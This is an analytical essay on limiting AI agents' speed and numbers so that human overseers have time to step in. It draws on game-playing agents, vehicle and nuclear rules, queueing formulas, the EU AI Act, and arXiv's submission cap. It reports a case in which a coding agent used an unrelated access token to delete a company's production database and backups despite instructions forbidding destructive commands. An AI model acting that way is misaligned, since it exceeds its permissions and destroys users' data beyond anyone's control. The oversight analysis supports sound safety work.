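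The revised agent's reactions were delayed in two ways. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. If every wait were that long and events came at random, an event would on average fall halfway through a wait, and the agent would respond after about 295 milliseconds. Uneven waits would make the average response time longer.

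The agent chose its own waits and could look more often during a battle, so this average did not limit its reaction speed. The only minimum delay was the 110 milliseconds, which came from the network and the computer, so faster hardware would have lowered it. A rule-writer who wants human reaction times has to set a minimum delay for every response.

### How low the cap could have gone

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under several limits and rated their strength, with higher scores for stronger players. The agent scored 1,540 at AlphaStar's actual limit, 1,536 at half that limit, 1,419 at a quarter and 1,145 at a tenth. Doubling the limit also lowered the score, to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training on refining small-scale fighting instead of learning varied strategies.

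In this test, DeepMind could have halved the cap with almost no loss in performance and avoided much of the argument over speed. The test used one map, one race and shortened training, and the opponents were other programs, so the result might not hold against professionals. It still gives developers a good reason to try a stricter cap before assuming their agent needs a looser one.

DeepMind's cap did not become a standard for the game. SCC, another StarCraft II agent, beat professionals in 2020 while averaging 250 to 400 actions per minute. Liu inferred from videos of its games that it had no camera restriction.

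### OpenAI Five and teamwork

OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the five-a-side game Dota 2, had a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, treats reaction time as the key measure of human dexterity in the game. It gives about 250 milliseconds as a typical human visual reaction time and says that reliable figures for professionals are hard to find. The nearest available reference was therefore the general population, although the agents' most important opponents were professionals.

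OpenAI Five beat a professional team and, in public games, 99.4% of its online opponents. Critics, including the journalist who compared its coordination to telepathy, still saw teamwork that no human team could match. Choi reports that all five agents shared their observations. When one human player spots an enemy, the others have to notice it on the map or hear about it, then work out what it means for them. Delaying each agent by 200 milliseconds doesn't remove that difference, so a fair cap for a team has to limit communication as well as reaction speed.

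### Writing a better cap

For a match against a particular professional, an organiser could take that player's recent replays, remove repeated and ineffective commands, and count the commands that remain in the fastest five seconds of fighting. That count would be the agent's short-term limit, and a lower rate over a full minute would be its long-term limit. The organiser should also count both sides' commands the same way, so an agent action that selects a unit, chooses an ability and sets a target should count as three.

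An experiment on strategy can use a stricter limit. The lowest combat peak that Korzekwa found for a winning professional was 215 actions per minute, or about 18 in five seconds. Because a person has won at that pace, a developer can't easily argue that the limit makes winning impossible. Liu proposes similar figures, with 15 effective actions in five seconds as one setting. He wants the agent to be mechanically weaker than people so that it has to win by cleverer tactics. He would also make a share of its commands go wrong, starting at 5%. A more realistic rule would make errors more common when the agent acts quickly or moves a long way across the screen, as they are for people.

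The agent should see the details of units, including its own, only when they are in the camera view. It should also have to bring a unit into view before selecting it, unless it uses the same shortcut keys as a human player.

No list like this will cover every advantage, and training rewards an agent for finding the ones that remain. AlphaStar used its fastest bursts in the battles where they helped most, and any agent that learns by winning is likely to do the same within its own cap. The organiser should therefore run practice matches before agreeing to the final terms, find the moments when the agent reaches its limits, and compare its play with the human rival's in the same situations.

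## Limits that leave a person time to step in

The StarCraft caps were based on the speed of players because the agent competed against them. An agent that issues refunds or manages a company's databases has no opponent, and the company probably wants it to work faster than the staff. Its limits should be based on the overseer instead, because it has to be slow enough for the overseer to step in before any damage grows too large.

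An employee's working speed is a poor guide to how slowly an agent must act for a person to have time to step in. An employee who issues refunds by hand knows the reason for each one, but an overseer has to work it out from the records, often after hours in which nothing went wrong.

Appointing an overseer doesn't guarantee control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has good evidence of what the agent is doing, enough time to study it, and both the authority and the practical means to change the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A limit on the agent's speed provides only the time, but without enough time a reviewer can make little use of the evidence, authority or button.

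### From the first sign to the stop

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent is doing, decide how to respond, and act. Let T be the time from the first sign of trouble until the agent stops. A supervisor of a refund agent might take 40 seconds to notice a run of odd refunds, 30 seconds to open a few and see that they are going to the wrong customers, 15 seconds to decide to halt the agent, and 5 seconds to find the control and use it. T is then 90 seconds.

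Ninety seconds is 360 times the quarter of a second that OpenAI's Dota 2 paper gave as a typical human visual reaction time. In a simple reaction test, people are already watching the right spot, know which signal to expect and have one response ready, so they have very little to notice, understand or decide. An overseer may be reading something else when the first sign appears, and that sign may be a single strange line in a log. The overseer also has to consider whether the agent is right and should be left alone.

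The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, sets separate time allowances for an alert driver and for one who has to take over. When such a car changes lane, it must not force a driver coming up behind to brake hard straight away. The rule in effect gives that driver about 1.4 seconds from the start of the manoeuvre. When the car signals its own driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. The rule-writers set these allowances, which are not measurements of drivers. The driver taking over needs longer than the driver behind, who is already steering and watching the road, because they may have been using the car's screen for something else and must first find out how fast the car is going, what the traffic is doing and why the car signalled.

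Neither figure will suit an overseer who has to read refunds or code. A company can measure its own T by planting harmless faults in the agent's work at unannounced times, including lunchtimes and the end of a shift, and recording how long the overseer takes to stop the agent. It should use a slow result, such as the 95th percentile, because if it used the median, half of all responses would take longer than the limit allows for.

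### Turning a response time into a cap

Suppose that each harmful action costs h, that the agent takes r actions a minute, and that every action is harmful from the first sign of trouble until the overseer stops it. The loss is then r × h × T, with T in minutes. If the company can tolerate a loss of L, it needs rhT ≤ L, and so

r ≤ L / (hT).

If T is 90 seconds (1.5 minutes), each wrong refund costs $20, and the tolerable loss is $1,000, the agent may issue at most 1,000 / (20 × 1.5), or about 33 refunds a minute. A person with a script could issue 600 a minute. An agent allowed to match that rate would send out 900 wrong refunds, worth $18,000, before anyone stopped it.

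The formula's assumption that every action is harmful is reasonable because software faults tend to repeat. An agent that has misread the refund policy for one customer will probably misread it for the next. The formula also assumes that the first bad refund is visible at once. If nobody could know about it until customers complained the next morning, the company would have to add that delay to T.

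A cap based on human working speed can be too high or too low. Korzekwa averaged 50 actions a minute in the StarCraft match, which is not a superhuman speed, yet a refund agent working at that rate could lose $1,500 in 90 seconds. At AlphaStar's revised limit of 264 actions a minute, it could lose $7,920 in the same time. But if the overseer could respond in ten seconds, the formula would allow 300 refunds a minute, far more than any clerk could issue by hand.

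The formula also determines the time window, which was awkward to choose in StarCraft, where a burst of actions can win a battle unfairly while the average stays low. Here the overseer cares only about the total loss before the stop. The agent may take at most L/h actions, here 50, in any period of length T, and the loss is $1,000 whether it spreads them out or takes them all in the first second and then waits. This limit covers everything the overseer watches, so several agents with the same fault would have to share it.

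T becomes very long when nobody is watching. If the overseer goes home for eight hours, the same 50 refunds have to last the whole night, which is about six an hour. The company could find someone to cover the night, or have the agent prepare refunds and leave them for the morning.

No rate is low enough when a single action can cost more than L. If the refund agent could also make a $5,000 transfer, L/h would be 0.2, so even one transfer in a window would be too many. Slowing the agent to one transfer a day would only postpone the first loss. Either the agent must wait for a person's approval before making the transfer, or the transfer must take effect late enough for a person to cancel it.

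Delaying an action's effect lengthens the reaction window, the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment it can no longer be stopped or undone. If the bank holds a transfer for an hour and shows it to the overseer immediately, the window is an hour, and an overseer with a T of 90 seconds has plenty of time.

| Kind of action | Example | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, final at once | A $20 refund | At most L/h actions in any period of length T |
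| Large loss, but someone can cancel it for a while | A transfer that the bank holds for an hour | A delay longer than T, and an immediate notice to the overseer |
| Large loss, final at once | An instant $5,000 transfer | A person's approval before the action |
| Easy and cheap to undo | An edit to a draft | No special delay |

When some actions could cause larger losses than others, the company can cap the total possible loss from all actions in any period of length T at L, instead of capping the number of actions.

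### How nuclear and driving rules allow for slow people

Engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. *Item B-17*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how in 1978 the regulator took up the timing of operators' actions. Plant designs at the time relied on operators to respond to some faults. After a pipe break, for example, operators of certain reactors had to switch the emergency cooling system between modes by hand, and how long they had depended on the size of the break.

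ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's standard on operator response times, has gone through several editions. *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) includes requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must do it. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets time requirements that a design must meet before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. It gives minimum response times, so a designer can't justify a weak design by assuming a very quick operator. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track those times.

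Some licensing analyses have assumed that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes of most accidents. That may be too cautious for the more common faults, and it means designers must show that the plant can stay safe for half an hour without operator action. The NRC's guidance on fires and similar accidents, which draws on the 1994 standard, aims to make manual actions both feasible and reliable. This distinction is also useful for AI agents. If the best overseer once stopped a test fault in 20 seconds, the company can't rely on a 20-second response, even though it is feasible.

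Nuclear engineers can't slow down a pipe break, so they automate the response when people would have too little time to act. An agent's developer can instead slow the agent down to give people time to step in.

UN Regulation No. 157 combines both approaches. It covers cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, and it sets out the handover in steps. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original text limited these cars to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

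Before any handover, the car has to keep checking that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and it demands a takeover after at most 15 seconds of warning. When it makes a demand, it must immediately suspend any films or other distractions on its own screens and strengthen the warning within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still hasn't responded, it may begin to stop itself, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and it turns on the hazard lights.

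For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second handover. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows down during the handover, it therefore has to issue the demand at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit.

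The ten seconds would be a weak safeguard if the car didn't stop itself when the driver wasn't ready in time. An agent that asks for approval needs an equally safe default, so it should not go ahead if nobody answers.

If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules cover vehicles that can operate with nobody ready to take over, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. A handover time is useless in such a vehicle, which must be able to reach safety without help.

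### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. With one request to Railway's API, which lets programs send it commands, the agent deleted the database that PocketOS's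 customers were using, along with its backups.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent deletes the database and its backups in nine seconds |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
| Saturday morning | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data; PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
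| Soon afterwards | Railway recovers the database |

The timings come from Crane, who had good reason to be angry, but Railway confirmed the central facts. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that the API ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. Both that account and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* report that PocketOS got all its data back. But Crane couldn't reverse the deletion, and by the time Railway could, the rental firms had spent their Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

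A cap on the agent's speed would have made no difference, because a single request did all the damage. A stop button would have been almost as useless, because the deletion took nine seconds and Crane, though quick by any ordinary standard, took ten minutes to respond. The project's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway.

Railway's web dashboard already had a better safeguard, which gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API. The delay is far longer than the ten minutes Crane took to raise the alarm, but it wouldn't help if nobody noticed the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a volume at six on a Friday evening, staff who returned at nine on Monday morning would be 15 hours too late.

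A notice makes that less likely. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, whereas the dashboard would have emailed a link to restore the volume. The customer's post doesn't mention an AI agent. A person could lose data the same way, which is a good reason to apply the delay to every deletion, whoever orders it.

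### Pausing before consequential decisions

A software agent can do harm in one obvious step, such as deleting a database, or gradually, by making a poor choice and building on it. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks an outside component for a program and writes everything that depends on it, including the tests, without asking anyone. A developer who disagrees with the choice at the end can reverse it only by redoing much of the work.

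Reichel and colleagues distinguish speed, the amount of software an agent produces in a given time, from pace, which is how that speed varies over time. An agent could write code at full speed for an hour, stop before it commits to a component, and continue once a developer has agreed. Another agent could produce the same amount over the day by working slowly and steadily, without stopping at the decision that matters. A cap on average speed would treat the two agents alike, although only the first gives the developer a useful chance to step in.

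Reichel and colleagues call the first approach deliberate pacing, which means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have real opportunities to oversee it. The agent might pause before acting on a consequential decision, hold back later work until someone finishes a review, or show its intermediate results at a different point. They don't recommend slow development for its own sake, and they accept that a developer can sometimes oversee an agent well by watching it work or reviewing the result.

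Pauses are hard to time because they can come too early or too late. If the agent pauses before it has explored the problem, the developer may not know enough to choose between two components. If it pauses after building on one of them, the developer knows enough to choose, but changing course would take a lot of work. Frequent pauses also take time and attention, and may not improve the result.

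A rough calculation can help a team decide where to put a pause. Let p be the chance that the reviewer will correctly change the agent's decision, R the rework time this would save, and c the time lost to the pause. On average, the pause saves time when pR > c. If the pause takes 15 minutes and has a 10% chance of saving five hours, the expected saving is 30 minutes, so the team should pause. If the agent is only choosing a name that anyone could change in five minutes, the same 10% chance gives an expected saving of 30 seconds, so the team should let it continue. If the pause comes too early, p is low because the reviewer can't yet tell a good decision from a bad one.

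Pauses at different stages also affect each other. A person who checks the requirements may prevent a mistake from spreading into the design and the code, and a careful code review can't always make up for wrong requirements. A team therefore can't judge each pause separately by how many faults it catches.

Deliberate pacing is still a proposal, which Reichel and colleagues drew from a review of 20 sources on why people slow down software development. Eight of the sources were academic and twelve were blogs and similar material. Most assume that developers write the code themselves, so time spent writing is also time spent thinking. An agent can produce code before anyone has thought about it. That is a plausible reason to add pauses, but no experiment has yet shown that they work. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before decisions and review afterwards,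 measuring how well developers spot and influence the agent's decisions and how much of a burden this puts on them.

### What Article 14 requires

European law already requires some AI systems to let a person intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as the administration of justice. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

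These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS might fall outside Article 14.

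Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the article can work as intended for agents. It relies on a person being able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. That is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several interact. Someone has to specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill switch, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody listed. Rollback is possible only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there isn't one.

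Under the Act, the provider has to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer has to assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the measures the provider specifies. A provider could recommend a pause before every large payment, and the deployer could perhaps leave it out.

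The PocketOS case supports their point about irreversible actions, since a button that works only after the damage is done doesn't give anyone effective control. Their point about speed is weaker as an objection to oversight in general, because an agent's speed is partly a design choice. Article 14 doesn't set a reaction time in seconds, but a provider could use the reaction window to make the word "effectively" testable. For each kind of serious harm, the provider would measure how long overseers take to respond and show that they can still prevent the harm after that time. If they can't, the provider would add a delay or require approval. This is one possible reading of Article 14, and neither the article nor *Regulating AI Agents* sets this test.

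### Delay only where undoing is hard

Another difficulty, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that oversight costs money and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it can work without people. A company that slowed its agent's every action to the speed of a human overseer would have little reason not to do the work by hand.

Most actions don't need the delay, however. Abdelwahab describes Railway's safeguards in similar terms: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them would be hard to reverse. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each action, approving all of them would take 333 hours, while approving only those 20 would take 40 minutes. The agent can search, draft, calculate and test at full speed between those approvals.

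This answer depends on someone classifying the actions correctly, and the agent is a poor choice for that job. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but a rule such as "ask before doing anything irreversible" fails if the agent wrongly classes the action as safe. Crane argues that the service receiving the command should enforce the check by requiring a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself. Narrower permissions help too. Crane complained that Railway's tokens gave far too much access, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. A token that could only manage web addresses would have blocked the deletion without slowing the agent's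 legitimate work.

Some actions are harder to classify than a deletion. Editing one file is easy to undo, but if an agent edits thousands, someone may need days to find and repair the bad changes. The formula can handle this if h includes the effort of the repair. Sending a confidential file to a stranger deletes nothing, but it can't be undone once the stranger has read the file. Delay can also cause harm, such as when an intruder is copying data and the agent has to cut them off. Like the car that brakes before a collision, the agent may need standing permission for a few protective actions that a person can easily reverse afterwards.

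For actions that need time, a company has to choose between a delay and an approval. A delay demands less attention because the overseer only has to act when something looks wrong, but a harmful action goes ahead if nobody looks. Requiring approval is safer while requests are rare, since nothing happens until someone agrees, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of requests a day may start to accept them without reading. Railway can reasonably use a 48-hour delay for deletions, since keeping a volume for two more days does little harm. A large payment to a new supplier is better suited to approval, because the company may never recover the money once it is sent.

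## Limits on how many agents run and how much they produce

Requiring a person's approval works only while that person can keep up with the requests. Suppose a company caps each agent at the working speed of one employee and then starts a hundred copies. Each copy stays within the cap, but together they produce as much as a hundred employees, and one overseer may be responsible for all of it. A company that hired a hundred people would soon find it needed managers too, but copies of an agent cost so little that a company can easily add them without adding overseers.

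People who review software already have this problem. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* reports 19,671 changes in the main intake period for the latest version of Linux, up from the usual 13,000 to 14,000. It attributes much of the growth to AI and describes the maintainers, who handle the changes, as "completely overwhelmed".

Slowing down each contributor's agent would not help the maintainers much if the number of agents kept growing. A safety limit therefore has to cover the combined work of all the agents that share an overseer. The limit should match review capacity, the amount of agent work the available people can properly check in a given time.

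### One decision at a time

Psychology experiments suggest that people make decisions largely one at a time. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and, a moment later, sees a letter. The participant has to press a key to show whether the tone was high or low, then name the letter. When the letter closely follows the tone, the participant takes longer than usual to name it, because the brain doesn't start choosing the second response until it has chosen the first.

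The psychologist Harold Pashler spent decades studying this finding, and Danjou's *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* applies it to supervising agents. Danjou, a chief executive who has between five and twenty agents running on a busy day, admits that going from laboratory reflexes to business decisions is a stretch. The laboratory delays do suggest that a person who receives ten requests at once will have to work through them in turn. But they last only a fraction of a second, so they don't show that nobody can supervise several agents over an hour.

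Switching between unrelated requests takes extra time. Danjou cites Gloria Mark's finding that people need more than 20 minutes to return fully to interrupted work, and Sophie Leroy's finding that some of their attention stays on the task they just left.

Researchers who wanted one operator to control several robots or drones called the number a person can run "fan-out". Danjou, following Olsen and Goodrich, calculates it by dividing neglect tolerance by interaction time. Neglect tolerance is how long a machine keeps doing useful work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can run about five.

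Operators perform worse before they reach that limit. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles each. With 16, the operators performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to decline once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

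People who run AI agents report similar or smaller numbers. Danjou can handle about six on a good day and is overwhelmed with fifteen. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four coding sessions open in parallel. These figures come from two people, and the right number depends heavily on the work. Danjou can leave an agent alone for hours on a long mechanical job, but on design work it needs a decision from him every couple of minutes.

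### Turning review time into a cap on numbers

A company can calculate its own cap from four quantities. Let n be the number of agents, a the number of actions each takes in an hour, p the share of those actions that need review, and s the number of minutes a proper review takes. The agents then create n·a·p reviews an hour, and the number of full-time reviewers they need is

n·a·p·s / 60.

Suppose each agent takes 20 actions an hour, a tenth of them need review, and each review takes two minutes. Each agent then needs four minutes of review an hour, so one reviewer can handle at most 15 agents. A hundred agents would need between six and seven reviewers. If every action needed review, one reviewer could not keep up with two agents.

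The formula also shows why a cap on the number of agents can fail in the same way as a cap on speed. Fifteen agents that each take 20 actions an hour create as much work as one agent that takes 300. A company that limits only n can still speed up its agents, and one that limits only a can still start more copies. Capping the whole product is safer and also avoids arguments about whether an agent that starts five helpers counts as one agent or six.

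At fifteen, the reviewer has no spare time, and the cap should be well below that. Requests arrive irregularly, so even a reviewer who has enough time on average will sometimes face several at once. In the simplest standard queue model, requests come at random, review times vary widely around their average, and one reviewer takes requests in order. The average time from request to decision is then s / (1 − ρ), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills.

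| Agents | Share of the reviewer's time | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 | 40% | 3.3 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Doubling the number of agents from six to twelve triples the average time to a decision, and adding two more triples it again. In this model, one request in twenty takes more than three times the average, so it takes over about ten minutes with six agents and over half an hour with twelve. These figures depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average with twelve agents would fall from ten minutes to six.

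These waits matter most when an agent keeps working while it waits for an answer. The time a request spends in the queue then adds to the overseer's response time, which lowers the rate at which the agent can safely act. With twelve agents, a request waits eight minutes on average before the reviewer opens it. The refund overseer in the earlier example needed 90 seconds to stop a faulty agent. Adding this wait would raise the response time to nine and a half minutes and cut the safe rate from 33 refunds a minute to about five.

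If the agent has to stop until someone answers, the wait uses up working time instead. The company can then tolerate a longer queue, although an impatient manager may press the reviewer to hurry.

The company can set the cap by choosing an acceptable average time to get a decision and calculating how many agents that allows. If it wants decisions within five minutes on average, the reviewer can be busy at most 60% of the time, which allows nine agents. The 70% threshold that Cummings and Guerlain suggested would allow ten.

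Both answers assume that s stays at two minutes as the number of agents grows, which is unlikely. A reviewer can remember what two agents are doing, but with twelve may have to read back through the record before each review. If that adds a minute per review, the reviewer reaches full capacity at ten agents instead of fifteen, and twelve would create a backlog that never clears. Danjou saves switching time by letting several agents finish and then reviewing their work together. This is sensible for drafts that can wait, but a request that contains the first sign of trouble also waits longer for review.

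The company should measure s by timing careful reviews, preferably ones in which the reviewer finds planted errors. If it timed reviewers on a busy day instead, it might record five seconds per request, and the formula would allow 360 agents per reviewer.

### When reviewers stop reading

Five seconds may be realistic for people who approve the actions of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure from earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

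A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to reject a routine command.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

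Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, even if they didn't know what for.

The drop from 17% to 5% supports a cap on how many requests one person handles in a session. But even the less tired testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and halving the number of agents would not have made these people good reviewers. They may have needed more information about what each command would do, or to review something else, such as the agent's plan. A developer can judge a plan because it describes the agent's goal, but may not understand a single command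 without seeing the twenty before it.

Many users bypass permission requests. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. An automatic approval rule reduces p in the formula, which allows more agents without making the work any safer. The company therefore has to set p according to how much harm an action could do, and keep busy reviewers from lowering it for convenience.

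### Caps that protect reviewers

Some institutions have set caps because their reviewers were overloaded. The best documented recent example is arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before journal review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. Since 2024, it has also limited each person to three papers under consideration at once.

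Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's reasons for its new cap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted people who went well beyond it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect from authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

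Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of moderators at between 150 and 300. If September's submissions had been shared equally, each moderator would have received between four and nine papers every day of the month, on top of their ordinary job.

Fairness was a second reason. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time by submitting many poor papers. People who submit good papers may then wait days or weeks. This is fairness between people in a queue rather than between rivals in a match, and it calls for each author to get an equal share of the moderators' time, whatever tools they use.

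The reference for the old informal limit was therefore an author working without AI, but this is only partly true of the new one. Two papers a month is an unusually high output for one person, so the cap still looks like a generous estimate of what someone can do without AI. The rules for what counts toward it are based more on the moderators' time. According to The Insider (2026), a rejected paper counts because moderators had to read it too, while a paper that its author withdraws before publication doesn't. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

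The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around this last rule by taking turns to upload. Even if nobody did, a cap on each person doesn't limit the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, another record. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce that many.

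October's total was 4.4% higher than September's. Going by the September totals in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, submissions had grown by an average of about 3.5% a month over the previous year, so the cap didn't produce an obvious slowdown. One month is too little to judge by, since the total might have been higher without the cap, and the cap may have shared moderators' time more fairly even as the total rose. But to protect its moderators, arXiv would have to base the limit on the number of papers they can check. If they could properly check 30,000 papers a month and 20,000 people wanted to submit, for example, the limit would have to average one and a half papers each.

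SocArXiv, a smaller archive for social science, set a limit that did not depend on how much each author produced. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. The pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, give SocArXiv time to write a policy, and encourage authors who write about AI to publish elsewhere. It directly reduced the total number of papers, but it delayed authors with one good paper about AI as long as those with many bad ones.

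The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The agency said that AI tools had helped some investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review process, and that few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year. The reference was thus close to the output of an ordinary investigator, and the agency cited fairness as well as reviewers' time. The cap has the same weakness as arXiv's, because it doesn't limit the number of investigators who apply.

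Wikipedia's rules for bots, which are programs that edit articles automatically, have a different basis. The English edition's policy has long advised about one edit every ten seconds for ordinary tasks and one every five seconds for urgent ones. The slower rate still allows 8,640 edits a day, far more than a person could make by hand, so it can't have been based on what an unaided editor can do. Under earlier versions of the policy, bots without approval were supposed to wait 30 to 60 seconds between edits. The purpose was to keep them from filling the lists of recent changes that human editors watch, rather than to ensure fairness between editors.

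A Wikipedia bot can work so fast because people review it before it starts. Its operator describes the task, volunteers inspect a small trial run, and the bot may then repeat the approved kind of edit thousands of times. Any editor can undo a bad edit. In the formula, the trial makes p very small. A trial works well for a bot that does one narrow job the same way every time, but people learn much less from a trial of an agent that chooses its own methods.

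### Fewer than ten agents, or ten thousand

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes a much stricter limit. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book about AI agents, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents working at the same time. Agents need a person to keep their behaviour good and accurate, and he thinks this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". No person or group of people could keep track of everything a larger group of agents did.

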